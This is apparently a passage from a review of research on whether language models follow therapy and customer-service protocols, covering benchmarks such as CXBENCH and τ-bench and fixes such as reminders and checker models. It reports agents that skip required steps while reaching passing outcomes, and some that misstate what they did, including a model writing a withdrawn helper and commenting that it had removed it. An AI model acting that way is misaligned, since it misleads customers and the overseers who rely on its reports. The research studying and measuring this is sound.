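Sinha and colleagues conclude that prompting moved the models in the right direction but could not overcome their bias toward validation. That fits two of the models. Gemma 3 chose to question the belief in 78% of its turns, so the claim that all three stayed biased toward validation conflicts with the paper's own counts. (Reviewers did still see a good deal of validation in Gemma's replies, whatever label the model had given them.)

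The evidence that the prompt's effect was small comes from a new measure, called Protocol Leverage Force:

$$F = \frac{w\,\Delta^2}{d+\varepsilon}.$$

Here *w* is the weight of the chosen strategy, and Δ is how much closer the guided reply is to the client's message than an unguided reply would be. *d* is the distance from the guided reply to the model's usual replies, and *ε* is how much those usual replies vary when someone rewords the prompt. All distances are between numerical representations of the text. The average *F* for the three models ranged from 1.18% to 1.34%.

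These percentages are easy to misread because *F* is not the share of replies that changed. Suppose *w* is 1, the guided reply is closer to the client's message by 0.1, and *d* + *ε* is 0.5. Then *F* is 0.01/0.5, or 2%. For *F* to reach 100%, the reply would have to be closer by about 0.71, a huge distance on this scale. In one of the paper's examples, a client claims to be the best employee the company has ever had and asks how they could be wrong about their coworkers. Without guidance, Gemma praised the client's confidence and then explained that talented people have blind spots. With guidance, it asked whether the client could remember any feedback that suggested room for improvement. *F* is only 1.6% in this example, even though the method really changed. Because Δ is squared, *F* is also the same whether a reply moves toward the client's words or the same distance away from them.

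Mistral often discarded a reply that the reviewers preferred to the one it sent. They preferred one of its two discarded candidates 59% of the time and would have kept its chosen reply only 22% of the time. However, the reviewers agreed with one another hardly more than chance would produce, so this finding is worth following up but is only weak evidence.

#### Too many questions

Larger and newer models behaved differently. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026), by a team based mostly at the health company Sword Health, sorts what therapists do into ten "moves". Five licensed psychologists who had not designed the categories tested them on transcripts, and a language model then labeled the remaining transcripts about as consistently as the psychologists did. The team tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra in two settings. In one, the model wrote the next line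 at each point in a real therapist's session. In the other, it led a session with a simulated client from the start. The table gives the percentage of turns that contained each move, averaged over the three models.

| Move | Human therapists | Models continuing a human session | Models leading a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for information | 27.4 | 64.4 | 46.0 |
| Reflecting or validating | 56.6 | 18.2 | 44.8 |
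| Offering an interpretation | 3.4 | 1.6 | 14.3 |
| Challenging a belief | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Teaching or practicing a skill | 8.3 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| Explaining how something works | 5.4 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

By this count, the models validated clients less than human therapists did and challenged them about as often, although the psychologists found challenges hard to label reliably. When one client said a divorce had left them depressed and anxious, the human therapist proposed working on the depression first, while 14 of the 16 replies sampled from the models only asked for more information.

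Two features of the study probably exaggerate the contrast. The human sessions were spoken, and the labeling rules count a lone "okay" as reflecting or validating. The models' prompt limited them to two sentences and one action per turn, instructed them to explore specifics, and allowed a single question with no preamble. A model following those instructions would ask many bare questions and would have trouble acknowledging an answer and asking the next question in the same turn, as therapists often do.

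When Baldo and colleagues described the ten moves in the system prompt, the models' average distance from the human mix of moves hardly changed, falling from 7.8 percentage points per move to 7.3. When they turned the moves into tools and required the model to call at least one before each reply, the distance fell to 4.2. GPT 5.6 Terra's distance fell from 9.3 to 2.2, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell only from 9.5 to 7.5. The improvement may come from requiring a choice rather than from the tool format, since the prompt that listed the moves did not require the model to pick one.

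A more human mix of moves is not necessarily better therapy, and the researchers do not claim it is. A model can ask fewer questions and still ask the wrong ones. With the tools, the chance that at least one of four sampled replies used the same move as the human therapist rose from 55% to 63%, counting only the moves that most of the psychologists had identified. This pass@k score is lenient because only one of the four replies has to match.

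### A benchmark on which models beat a psychiatrist

Prompted models have done best at motivational interviewing. Jha and colleagues gave ten models a detailed prompt and had them write therapist replies for 96 practice transcripts about alcohol or tobacco. An addiction psychiatrist wrote replies for the same transcripts, with no time limit. Eight of the ten models reached at least fair competence on all four of the main MITI measures. None of them confronted a client or did anything else the method prohibits. The best two, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes ranked above the psychiatrist.

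The team then tested the three strongest models on 34 recorded sessions with patients at an addiction clinic in India, and the models did better than the psychiatrist who had conducted the sessions. At least 96% of their reflections were complex, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's, and they made at least 2.8 reflections per question, compared with 1.2. In a combined ranking that also penalized long replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 26 of the 34 sessions and the psychiatrist in seven. Two other psychiatrists tried to distinguish the models' replies from the human ones in the practice transcripts. They were right 56% of the time, while always guessing "AI" would have been right 67% of the time.

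These results are good evidence that a model can produce the statements the method asks for, on demand and without the forbidden ones. Whether they make better therapy is less certain. Jha and colleagues warn that the advantage may come from the scoring, because a natural "yeah" earns nothing and a complex reflection always counts. The psychiatrist's typical turn in the real sessions was seven words long, while the models' were between 27 and 46. In the practice transcripts, the psychiatrist was also better at affirming clients, stressing their freedom to choose and inviting collaboration. Research that the paper cites links those statements most strongly to clients talking about change. (She was also one of the two raters. The transcripts didn't name the therapist, but she may have recognized her own lines.)

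A complex reflection can also add something that isn't true. One patient described a father who drank heavily in the mornings, then said he himself had stayed away from alcohol until he graduated because he was "more into sports". Gemini reflected this as a very conscious choice to take a different direction from his father. The patient may have felt that way, but he hadn't said so.

### Replying to a transcript and conducting a session

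At each point in the benchmark, a model received what the real patient and psychiatrist had said so far and wrote one reply. The researchers scored that reply but continued with the psychiatrist's actual words, so the model never held a conversation. This keeps the comparison fair, since every therapist answers the same patient, but it removes several things that make a session difficult.

The patient never reacts to the model. When the patient with the alcoholic father said his father drank his alcohol straight, the psychiatrist asked "No dilution?" and he answered "No, nothing." The models offered long reflections there, and nobody knows how he would have responded. A patient might find dozens of such reflections in a row tiresome, but the score adds them up as if they had formed a session.

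A model continuing a therapist's session also has no earlier mistakes of its own to imitate, and it benefits from the therapist's plan. These advantages can make a large difference. In Baldo and colleagues' table, models would continue an exercise that a therapist had begun but almost never began one themselves. They taught or practiced a skill in 7.6% of turns when they continued a human session, close to the therapists' rate, but in only 0.3% when they led the session.

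The 27 sessions in Iftikhar and colleagues' studies fall in between. The client's lines were fixed, but GPT-4 wrote the counselor's replies, and the researchers left out client messages that no longer fit. Simulated clients do react, but they are unrealistically compliant, a problem that also affects other tests.

Scores from whole sessions are lower. Jha and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4o held 45-minute conversations with actors and scored 2.5 for technique and 2.7 for the relationship, both below the threshold for fair competence. In another study, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus counseled simulated clients in Japanese and scored between 2 and 3.5. Both studies used older models, and the first used a much simpler prompt, so the lower scores can't be attributed entirely to conducting a whole session.

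This evidence doesn't settle whether a model becomes a worse therapist as a session goes on. Moore and colleagues came closest to testing this by placing the same ten messages after 0, 50, 100 or more turns of real therapy transcripts. The added conversation made the models' replies slightly better. But a human therapist had supplied the earlier replies, and the test message was often unrelated to the preceding conversation.

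OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. The model itself wrote the earlier replies in those conversations, and a user may have spent hours with it before mentioning suicide. The statement is about safety behavior that OpenAI trains into its product, so it doesn't measure how well a model follows a therapy method.

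## Customer service: right results reached without the required steps

Unlike a therapy session, a customer-service call usually has a result that a program can check, such as a refund in the company's records. Researchers have built their tests of service agents (models that can look up and change records) around such results. This makes the tests quick to score, but an agent can produce the right records while skipping steps that the company or the law requires.

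### How researchers test a service agent

τ-bench set the pattern in 2024. The model gets the company's policy in its system prompt, along with tools for reading and changing a database, and talks to a simulated customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that correct handling would have produced.

In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can have only one of the two, she wants whichever saves more money, and she asks what each would save. The agent passes if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and if its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score is

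$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where each part is 0 or 1. Nothing else about the conversation counts, hence the unconfirmed returns that Yao and colleagues admit their scoring can accept.

Some procedural rules do affect the final records. The retail policy allows only one exchange per order, so the agent has to collect all the items before it uses the exchange tool. In one run, GPT-4o exchanged the first item immediately and could not exchange the second, which left the database incorrect.

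Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) extended the method in *τ²-bench*, which adds technical support for phones. The simulated customer has a simulated phone and must do things such as turn off airplane mode when the agent asks. The policy sets out troubleshooting steps, but the score for these tasks depends only on the final state, such as whether the phone has a connection. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both from 2025, solved almost none of the tasks that needed more than seven actions. Longer tasks also have more steps to get wrong, so this result isn't evidence of drift.

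*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) checked 456 published runs of these telephone tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, against 20 rules taken from the policy. One rule requires the agent to check the phone's status bar before trying any fix on a device with no service. The agent broke this rule in 92 of the 113 runs where it applied. By contrast, it never broke the rule to identify the customer before changing an account, which applied in 302 runs. The tools probably helped the agent follow that rule. For example, the tool for turning on roaming requires a customer ID.

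The status-bar figure needs some caution because the audit decided when the rule applied using information about the phone's hidden fault, which the agent didn't have. The agent may have missed some checks because it never found out that the phone had no service.

Which steps count as required also depends on who lists them. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a τ²-bench run that earned full marks although the agent canceled a reservation without looking it up again afterward to confirm the change. Confirming is a sensible precaution, but the requirement came from a plan that the researchers' checking tool predicted, so the agent may not have broken any rule in its prompt.

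### The same bank dispute, with and without a notice

CXBENCH, published in October 2026, scores the result and the process separately. Yu and colleagues explain why with the example of a bank customer who reports an unauthorized transaction. Some banks require customers who report an error orally to confirm it in writing. Under Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, these banks must tell the customer about the requirement and where to send the confirmation at the time of the oral report.

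Two agents file the same dispute, but only one gives the customer the notice. The bank's records are identical in both cases. The customer who didn't get the notice probably hangs up thinking everything is settled, unaware that the bank is waiting for a letter.

To test for omissions like this, Yu and colleagues extracted 55 duties from published regulations and condensed them into 53 "rule cards". Each card states where a duty comes from, when it applies and what evidence in the transcript would show that the agent had met it. The team then built 120 tasks, 20 in each of six regulated fields. A program checks order and permission. In the bank dispute, for example, the notice has to come before the agent asks the customer to confirm the details. The regulation doesn't mention that moment; the team chose it because a test could observe it. An LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, handles questions of meaning,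 such as whether the agent promised a result that it couldn't guarantee. If the agent fails any item, however minor, its process is marked as failed.

Seven models did each task once, for 840 runs in total. The agent reached the right outcome in 582 runs (69.3%), but it also followed the process in only 116 (13.8% of all runs). The other 466, or 80.1% of the runs with the right outcome, were false-passes that broke at least one process requirement.

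| Model | Right outcome | Right outcome and process | False-passes, as a share of right outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7% | 15.0% | 76% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 2.5% | 96% |

GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, reached the right outcome about as often as GPT-5.4 but almost never followed the required process while doing so. The ranking of the middle models is less certain, because only six of the 21 pairwise comparisons were statistically significant. None of the seven models is among the strongest as of December 2026.

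The simulated customer may partly explain why agents reach the right result without following the required steps. The customer reviews a draft before it becomes final and confirms it only if the important details are right, so an agent that enters the wrong amount gets a chance to correct it. The customer doesn't check whether the agent has followed the regulations, so nobody objects to a missing notice. Real customers also know what they lost but seldom know what the bank has to tell them.

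### Differences between the six fields

Pooling the seven models gives 140 runs in each field.

| Field | Right outcome | Right outcome and process | False-passes, as a share of right outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 94% | 6% | 94% |
| Government benefits | 84% | 4% | 95% |
| Insurance | 81% | 18% | 78% |
| Utilities | 76% | 26% | 65% |
| Telecommunications | 67% | 26% | 61% |
| Healthcare | 14% | 2% | 84% |

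Healthcare has the lowest combined score because the agents reached the right outcome in only 19 of 140 runs, which left few successes for the process check to reject. In banking, by contrast, they filed almost everything correctly but failed on process. Yu and colleagues don't explain the low number in healthcare, which may reflect a fault in the tasks or the outcome check as well as in the models.

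In the other fields, a few recurring duties could greatly affect the results. Each field has 20 tasks but an average of only about nine of the 53 rule cards, so the same duty can come up many times. If models habitually leave out a required notice, most of a field's runs could fail. The insurance figures partly support this. In 47 of the 88 insurance false-passes, agents broke a rule that requires them to read a summary of the policy before checking whether the caller has the authority to report a claim.

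But when Yu and colleagues took that rule out of the grading for six of the models, the largest gain was only six extra passes, for Qwen3.6 Plus. Most runs that broke the rule had evidently failed on something else too, so one badly designed rule can't explain the low scores in insurance.

### How far to trust the process verdicts

Most of the 466 false passes depend on the LLM judge's verdict. The judge alone rejected 329, the program alone rejected 38, and both rejected 99. To check the judge, a software-engineering expert read 120 runs by GPT-5.4 mini. The expert agreed with 83 of the judge's 87 fail verdicts (95%) but only 23 of its 33 pass verdicts (70%).

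A run that the judge failed is therefore quite likely to have a real fault, but the judge may well have missed faults in runs it passed. It was slightly too lenient in this sample, passing 33 runs when the expert would have passed 27. If the same holds elsewhere, the true share of fully compliant runs is below 13.8%. But the team had used these 120 runs to refine the judge, so it could agree with the expert less often on new runs. The expert was also an engineer, not a specialist in regulation. Replacing the judge with GPT-6 Astra on 720 of the runs raised the combined pass rate only from 13.9% to 14.7%, although GLM-5.1's rose from 21.7% to 28.3%.

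A bigger difficulty is that the agents may not have been told every rule they were graded on. Each agent received policy instructions, but according to the paper's appendix, these need not include the complete grading criteria. The insurance rule about reading the summary first, for example, comes from institutions' own workflows and isn't spelled out in the regulations that the benchmark cites, so an agent that was never told about it had little chance of inferring it. Rerunning the tasks with every graded rule in the prompt would show how many of the failures occurred because agents didn't know the rules.

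How strictly the runs are graded also matters. In one insurance run, GPT-5.4 mini gave the required notices with its first draft of a request and then corrected the draft. The judge objected, among other things, that the agent had not properly carried the notices over to the new version. Many supervisors would forgive that, but they would be less likely to forgive the agent for never checking the caller's authority to report the claim, a fault the program found in the same run.

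### Who submits the form

By default, the agent in CXBENCH only prepares a draft, which the surrounding software submits after the customer confirms it. Yu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with tools that let it submit directly. The number of runs with both the right outcome and the right process fell from 25 of 120 (20.83%) to one (0.83%).

The agent had a tool for submitting, but the grading rules prohibited it from submitting anything itself, so using the tool counted as a failure. This seems to weaken the apparently strong argument for keeping the submit button away from the model.

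The researchers rescored the runs without any of the checks that concern how a draft gets submitted. Direct submission then scored 18.33%, against an unchanged 20.83%. The difference is three runs, and the 95% interval extends from a loss of ten points to a gain of five. (The paper says that both modes use the same recorded conversations. Their outcome rates differ, at 64.17% and 67.50%, so the agent probably ran the tasks separately in each mode.)

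The fairer comparison has its own drawback, because the researchers removed the ban along with the checks that the customer had confirmed the draft and that the submitted details matched it. Both checks matter to the customer, whoever submits the form. When the researchers removed only the ban, nine runs passed instead of 22. GPT-5.4 may sometimes have submitted a draft without proper confirmation, or the remaining checks may not have suited direct submission. The published totals don't show which explanation is correct.

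The software guarantees only that drafting, confirmation and submission happen in that order. The experiment provides no evidence that this control also makes the agent better at the rest of the process, such as telling the customer about the letter.

### What the agent did and what it told the customer

Cao and colleagues found a similar gap within τ-bench itself. They rescored runs by three models from 2025 and counted a success only if it also met six conditions. The agent had to follow the policy, describe the policy correctly, report data accurately, have done what it claimed, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions. They call a run that gets full marks but fails any of these conditions a *corrupt success*.

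| Model | Retail, original score | Retail, all conditions met | Airline, original score | Airline, all conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the field. Consistency dropped even more. The chance that GPT-5 would succeed in all four attempts at a retail task fell from 58% to 24%, and for the other two models it fell below 5%.

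Judging actions and statements separately exposes failures that a list of required steps would miss. In one airline run, a customer complained about a delayed flight and falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member. It changed nothing in the database and transferred her to a human colleague, so it got full marks. But its summary for the colleague described her as a Gold member, which could have led the airline to give her compensation she wasn't entitled to. In another run, Kimi K2 Thinking made the right change to a booking but told the customer that an 11 p.m. flight would leave at 5 p.m.

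The researchers read all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt successes. They list actions or decisions that broke policy in 50 of them and false or unsupported statements about the policy in 58, with some runs in both groups. Skipped steps were not the main fault of either agent. The range of 27% to 78% therefore includes misinformation as well as broken procedure.

GPT-5's figure of 27% is also far below the 68% for the newer GPT-5.4 in CXBENCH. This difference is probably due more to the tests than to the models. Yu and colleagues built their tasks around duties that don't show in the final result, while τ-bench's tasks include such duties only incidentally. Neither figure would be a good estimate for a particular company's agent.

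The manual reading confirmed 94% to 95% of the flagged cases for each model. It covered only runs that the judge had flagged, so it can't show how many violations the judge missed.

It also found cases in which the original scoring would have punished good service. In one, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a basic economy ticket, which the policy didn't allow. GPT-5 refused, but found her another flight and offered to book it, which was allowed. She agreed, but the simulator ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 never made the booking. It got full marks because the database was unchanged. It would have scored zero if the conversation had lasted one more turn and it had booked the flight she wanted.

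### Procedures written as code

An LLM judge is unnecessary if every required step is a tool call. In *SOPBench*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote the procedures for seven kinds of customer service as computer programs and gave the agents the same procedures in ordinary language. The programs serve as the answer key for more than 900 test cases.

The paper's first version, *AgentOrca*, explains why this takes three checks. Before scheduling a driving test, an agent has to verify that the customer is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test. Suppose a 30-year-old who has passed asks for an appointment, and the agent books it without looking anything up. The database is correct, so the run passes the first check, which covers the final records. The customer is eligible, so the run also passes the second, which tests whether the conditions for the booking hold. Only the third check,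 which compares the order of the tool calls with a map of which steps must come before others, shows that the agent skipped the verification.

An agent can reach the right result by guessing when the customer qualifies. The researchers therefore varied which conditions each customer met, so that an agent that approved everyone would also book tests for ineligible customers.

SOPBench tested 18 models that are now old. Reasoning models such as o4-mini did best, while many other strong models passed only 30% to 50% of the cases. A pass requires both the right result and the right procedure, so the pass rate is more comparable to CXBENCH's combined score than to τ-bench's original score.

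The verdicts don't depend on another model's judgment, which is an advantage over CXBENCH, but a check of tool calls can't cover what the agent says. It would show that the agent looked up the customer's age, but not that it told a bank customer where to send a letter. In CXBENCH, the program alone would have missed 329 false-passes that the judge rejected.

### Why a final-result score can't guide a developer

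A developer improves an agent by changing something, such as the prompt, and comparing scores. If the score depends only on the final records, a prompt that reliably produces the written-confirmation notice scores the same as one that never does, as long as both leave the same records. The scores then give the developer no reason to prefer the first prompt. The second might even score slightly higher, because its conversations are shorter and have fewer places to go wrong. Training has the same problem if only the final result earns a reward.

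Yao and colleagues inadvertently showed how little of a policy such a score can reflect when they removed the policy from the prompt and reran the agents. In retail, GPT-4o's success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so it had evidently been solving most of these tasks with common sense. It fell from 33.2% to 10.8% in the airline tasks, where the policy contains rules that determine the result, such as how many bags a passenger may check for free. A final-result score can reflect whether an agent follows rules of that kind, but it doesn't directly measure whether the agent takes required steps that leave the result unchanged.

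Scoring only the agent's reply has the opposite weakness, because an agent can report success when the records are wrong. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. For four systems, grading only the final reply overstated the success rate by 10.5 to 11 percentage points compared with also checking the agent's actions and the records.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) and *PolicyGuide* (2026) present systems designed to keep agents within a policy, but both use τ²-bench's success score, which can include statements about the conversation but doesn't check every step. *Beyond IVR* instead introduces a measure of how well an agent follows a multi-step policy.

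CXBENCH's totals give an idea of how much a developer could overlook. The share of runs that pass both checks is the share with the right outcome multiplied by the share of those that also followed the process:

$$0.693 \times 0.199 \approx 0.138.$$

A final-result score measures only the first factor. If a team raised that factor to 100% and the second stayed the same, about 20% of runs would pass both checks. If the team instead corrected the process in all the runs that already reach the right result, 69% of runs would pass both checks, but the final-result score would not change.

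## Reminders, checklists and software that enforces the steps

A clinic that rents a model over the internet can change the text the model receives and put software between the model and the actions it attempts, but it can't retrain the model or change how it distributes attention, as split-softmax does. The fixes available to the clinic range from a two-sentence reminder to a second model that follows the whole call.

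### Repeating the instruction

Repeating every rule at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 points in MMMT-IF. *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, from September 2026, compares what text to repeat and when. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, in a total of 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. After every four turns, all four models rated how strongly the latest messages showed ADHD symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 54.

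In some conversations, the software inserted a two-sentence reminder of the persona, and in others the full persona description again. It did this either three times on a fixed schedule or whenever the rating had moved more than about four points from its first value. In another version, a monitoring model identified which symptoms had faded and wrote a short correction based on them. The software removed each insertion after one reply.

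| Inserted text | Timing | Average rating, start and end | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 and 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 26.9 and 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | After drift | 26.6 and 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 26.3 and 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | After drift | 26.2 and 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored correction | After drift | 26.6 and 18.9 | 87% |

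The 87% covers only the decline after the eighth turn, when insertions could begin. Over the whole conversation, the tailored correction reduced the average fall from 19.9 points to 7.7, or by 61%. The monitor also used the same 18 symptom ratings that produced the final score, so the student may have learned to show what the raters were counting. Even so, a correction that names the missing behavior is promising for a triage line, where it could be as simple as "You have not asked about chest pain."

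Waiting for drift worked no better overall than the fixed schedule, and it usually led to more insertions (a median of four or five). The effect of an insertion also wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, the rating rose by an average of 0.8 points across intervals with a full persona insertion and fell by 5.2 points across intervals without one, though the second figure includes the early decline before any insertion. A clinic would probably do better to insert the protocol before every reply and have the software remove each copy afterward so that they don't accumulate.

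Zhu and Yuan tried this with ordinary rules. Placing the active rule before each reply recovered 62% of the lost compliance and used 13% more tokens. But when they restated a rule after a failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro fully recovered in only 25 of its 47 failed cases and did not recover at all in nine. This makes sense if the model already knew the rule but failed to apply it.

### Keeping a record of the rules in force

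An automatic reminder can do harm if it isn't updated when the rules change. When Zhu and Yuan had users replace a rule but left the old one in the reminder, models followed the old rule in 74.3% of cases. With an updated reminder, they never followed the old rule.

*Dead text or binding clause?*, by a different Zhu (2026), presents ReBIND, a system that keeps a record of the rules outside the model. When the user withdraws a rule, the software marks its entry as withdrawn. Before the model answers, the software compiles the rules still in force into a numbered list and sends the model that list instead of the conversation.

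In the tests, a user asked for a Python function and several empty helper functions, then withdrew the request for one of the helpers. Without the record, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote that helper anyway in 1% of runs with two helpers, 24% with five and 40% with eight. This failure is called *relapse*. In one run, the model wrote the helper and added a comment saying that it had removed the helper. Two stronger models did not relapse in about 600 runs each.

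With the compiled list, the model never relapsed in 2,968 runs. The list left out the withdrawn helper's name, so the model had nothing to copy, which makes the result less surprising. It is still a good reason to delete old rules instead of relying on the model to ignore them. The method used 1.49 times as many tokens per task. In a related test, it raised the share of replies that a program could not read as code from 0.2% to 6.0%.

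Zhu also tested a simpler fix, a one-sentence note saying that the user had withdrawn the rule. The relapse rate fell from 13.5% to 8.7% with this note, but was 14.0% with an irrelevant note of similar length.

Varshney and Yadav (2026) found in *StateWise* that reminding a model of withdrawn rules can make it more likely to follow them. Users added, changed and withdrew formatting rules, such as writing in capitals or avoiding commas, over four to eight turns. With no record of the rules, Llama 3.1 8B kept following 13.0% of the withdrawn ones. With a record of only the active rules, it followed 14.8%. The figure rose to 38.0% when the record also listed the withdrawn rules under a heading with an instruction not to follow them.

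Varshney and Yadav explain their result as priming, since a sentence that forbids something also mentions it. Priming doesn't explain why Zhu's note helped. His note concerned a single rule, whereas Varshney and Yadav's record repeated every withdrawn rule at every turn, alongside the rules the model had to follow. The tasks and models also differed, and nobody has tested which difference matters.

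Listing only the active rules is the safer choice. In Varshney and Yadav's test, it raised the share of conversations without any failure from 29% to 39%. But the researchers had scripted every change, so their software didn't have to detect any. Software in real use would have to recognize a change from the user's words, and the untrained model did worse when asked to keep the record itself. A triage protocol seldom changes during a call, so the result matters to a clinic mostly when it edits the prompt. A clinic that drops a rule should delete it from the prompt rather than add a line saying that it no longer applies.

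Software that shortens long conversations also has to protect the standing rules. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps lasting instructions in a separate block at the start. It includes earlier exchanges in full, compresses them or leaves them out, depending on how closely they match the current question. A ban on naming doses has little in common with a question about a sore knee, so a search by topic could easily leave the ban out. Without the separate block, the score for following instructions fell from 8.18 to 1.95. The method involves training small additions to the model, and the tests covered only models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters.

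### Giving the procedure one step at a time

Writing a procedure out in more detail can make a model follow it less closely. *FASTRIC* (Jin, 2025) described a simple math-tutoring procedure at four levels of detail and scored how closely models followed it, from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 1.00 at the three most detailed levels, but ChatGPT-5 fell from 0.90 at the third level to 0.39 at the fourth, which spelled out every action and pause. This result comes from one small procedure, but it is a reason to test a longer prompt before assuming that it is clearer.

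Software can instead show the model only its current step. *Beyond IVR* (2026) tests this with the JourneyBench benchmark, which represents each procedure as a graph. Every node is a task with its own instructions and tools, and every connection has a condition for moving to the next task. In a loan application, for example, the agent verifies the customer's identity, then checks credit, finances and risk before making a decision. The benchmark has 703 conversations in online retail, loans and telecommunications. In some of them, a tool fails or the customer can't supply a required detail, so the agent has to stop at the right point.

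JourneyBench's coverage score is strict. If the agent makes any missing, extra or misplaced tool call, the conversation scores 0. Otherwise, its score is

$$\frac{\text{details entered correctly}}{\text{details required}},$$

summed over all the tool calls. An agent that makes the right three calls and enters five of six details correctly scores 0.83, while one that skips a call scores 0. The benchmark averages these scores over all conversations.

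The researchers compared two agent designs. One gets the whole procedure in its system prompt, with the branches written as if-then statements. The other gets only the current task and its tools. After each tool call, ordinary code checks the result, chooses the next task and replaces the prompt. The table lists the score for the whole procedure first, then the score for one step at a time.

| Model | Nothing goes wrong | A tool fails | A detail is missing |
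|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 and 0.87 | 0.51 and 0.86 | 0.31 and 0.53 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.72 and 0.72 | 0.33 and 0.82 | 0.26 and 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.23 and 0.50 | 0.29 and 0.78 | 0.24 and 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.24 and 0.31 | 0.26 and 0.35 | 0.26 and 0.33 |

With the step-by-step design, GPT-4o's average across the three fields rose from 0.564 to 0.717. GPT-4o mini reached 0.649, which was higher than GPT-4o's score with the whole procedure. Neither GPT model improved in cases where everything went smoothly. Their gains came from cases where an agent with the whole procedure carried on after a failure or without the necessary information. The step-by-step design makes this difficult because the later tools aren't available yet.

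All four models are old, and a current model may need less help. Like SOPBench's check, the score covers only tool calls. The researchers work for Observe.AI, which uses the step-by-step design on more than 6,000 customer calls a day. That is good evidence that the design is practical, but not that it would suit a medical call.

### Checking each action against the conversation

A different approach leaves the agent free to talk but checks certain actions before they happen. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a second model that runs whenever the agent tries to change a record. It receives the company's policy, a checklist for that type of action and the whole conversation, and marks each requirement as met or not met. If any requirement is not met, it blocks the action and tells the agent what to do, such as offering travel insurance and waiting for an answer.

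The researchers tested it on the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench. They always used the same model as agent and checker, so a weaker model never had help from a stronger one. They also tested ToolGuard, which checks the details of the action with ordinary code. The table shows pass^4, the rate of success in all four attempts.

| Agent | No check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
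| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

PolicyGuard's gains of 6 to 12 percentage points amount to three to six tasks per agent. The three agents gained 15 tasks in total, and 13 of those required the agent to refuse the customer's request. The checker was therefore good at stopping forbidden changes but did little to help agents complete permitted ones. It still made all three agents more reliable, which the code-only check did not.

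About two-thirds of the airline policy's requirements concern things like consent, summaries and the order of events. A program that receives only a booking's details can't check whether the customer agreed to it, so it can only allow every change or block every change. When the researchers hid the conversation from PolicyGuard's checker, it blocked changes, and none got through in the 104 runs that needed one.

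#### Guiding the agent between actions

A check on record changes comes too late when a procedure consists mostly of questions and instructions. In τ²-bench's telephone support tasks, an agent can work through a sequence of steps without changing a record itself. With GPT 5.4, PolicyGuard raised pass^4 on these tasks only from 19% to 20%.

*PolicyGuide* (August 2026), by the same team, follows the conversation from the start. A language model first turns the company's policy into a graph of required steps. Before each of the agent's replies, a checking model finds the customer's place in the graph and sends the agent guidance on the first unmet step. Code, rather than either model, stores the position between turns. Pass^4 on the telephone tasks rose to 61%. The average over airline, retail and telephone tasks rose from 42% to 62%, although retail gained less than two points.

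The researchers also audited the telephone runs against the workflow, and PolicyGuide had the best procedural compliance.

The improvement seems to require both an explicit procedure and something other than the agent to keep track of it. When the researchers put the graph in the agent's own prompt and removed the outside checker, pass^4 fell from 58% to 35% on 40 retail tasks. It rose from 25% to 33% on 40 telephone tasks, but the full system reached 68% on those. An outside checker that had the policy text but no graph reached 35% on the telephone tasks.

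PolicyGuide blocks only the first unauthorized change after each customer message. It sends the agent a correction, then lets further attempts through until the customer's next message, so an agent can still violate the procedure by ignoring the correction and immediately repeating the change.

### Which triage rules software can enforce

These designs suggest that software can enforce parts of the invented triage protocol by controlling the order of steps, requiring a confirmation and withholding permission for an action. The model still has to interpret what the caller means.

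| Rule | What software can enforce | What depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the patient's age | No advice until the record contains an age | Noticing that the caller gave her own age and not her son's |
| Ask about danger signs before advice | No advice until the record has an answer for each sign | Asking a useful follow-up when the answer is "not really" |
| Send chest pain to emergency care | Emergency advice whenever the record says "chest pain" | Recognizing chest pain in "it's like someone sitting on me" |
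| Never name a dose | A block on numbers followed by "milligrams" | Avoiding "give him two of the small spoons" |
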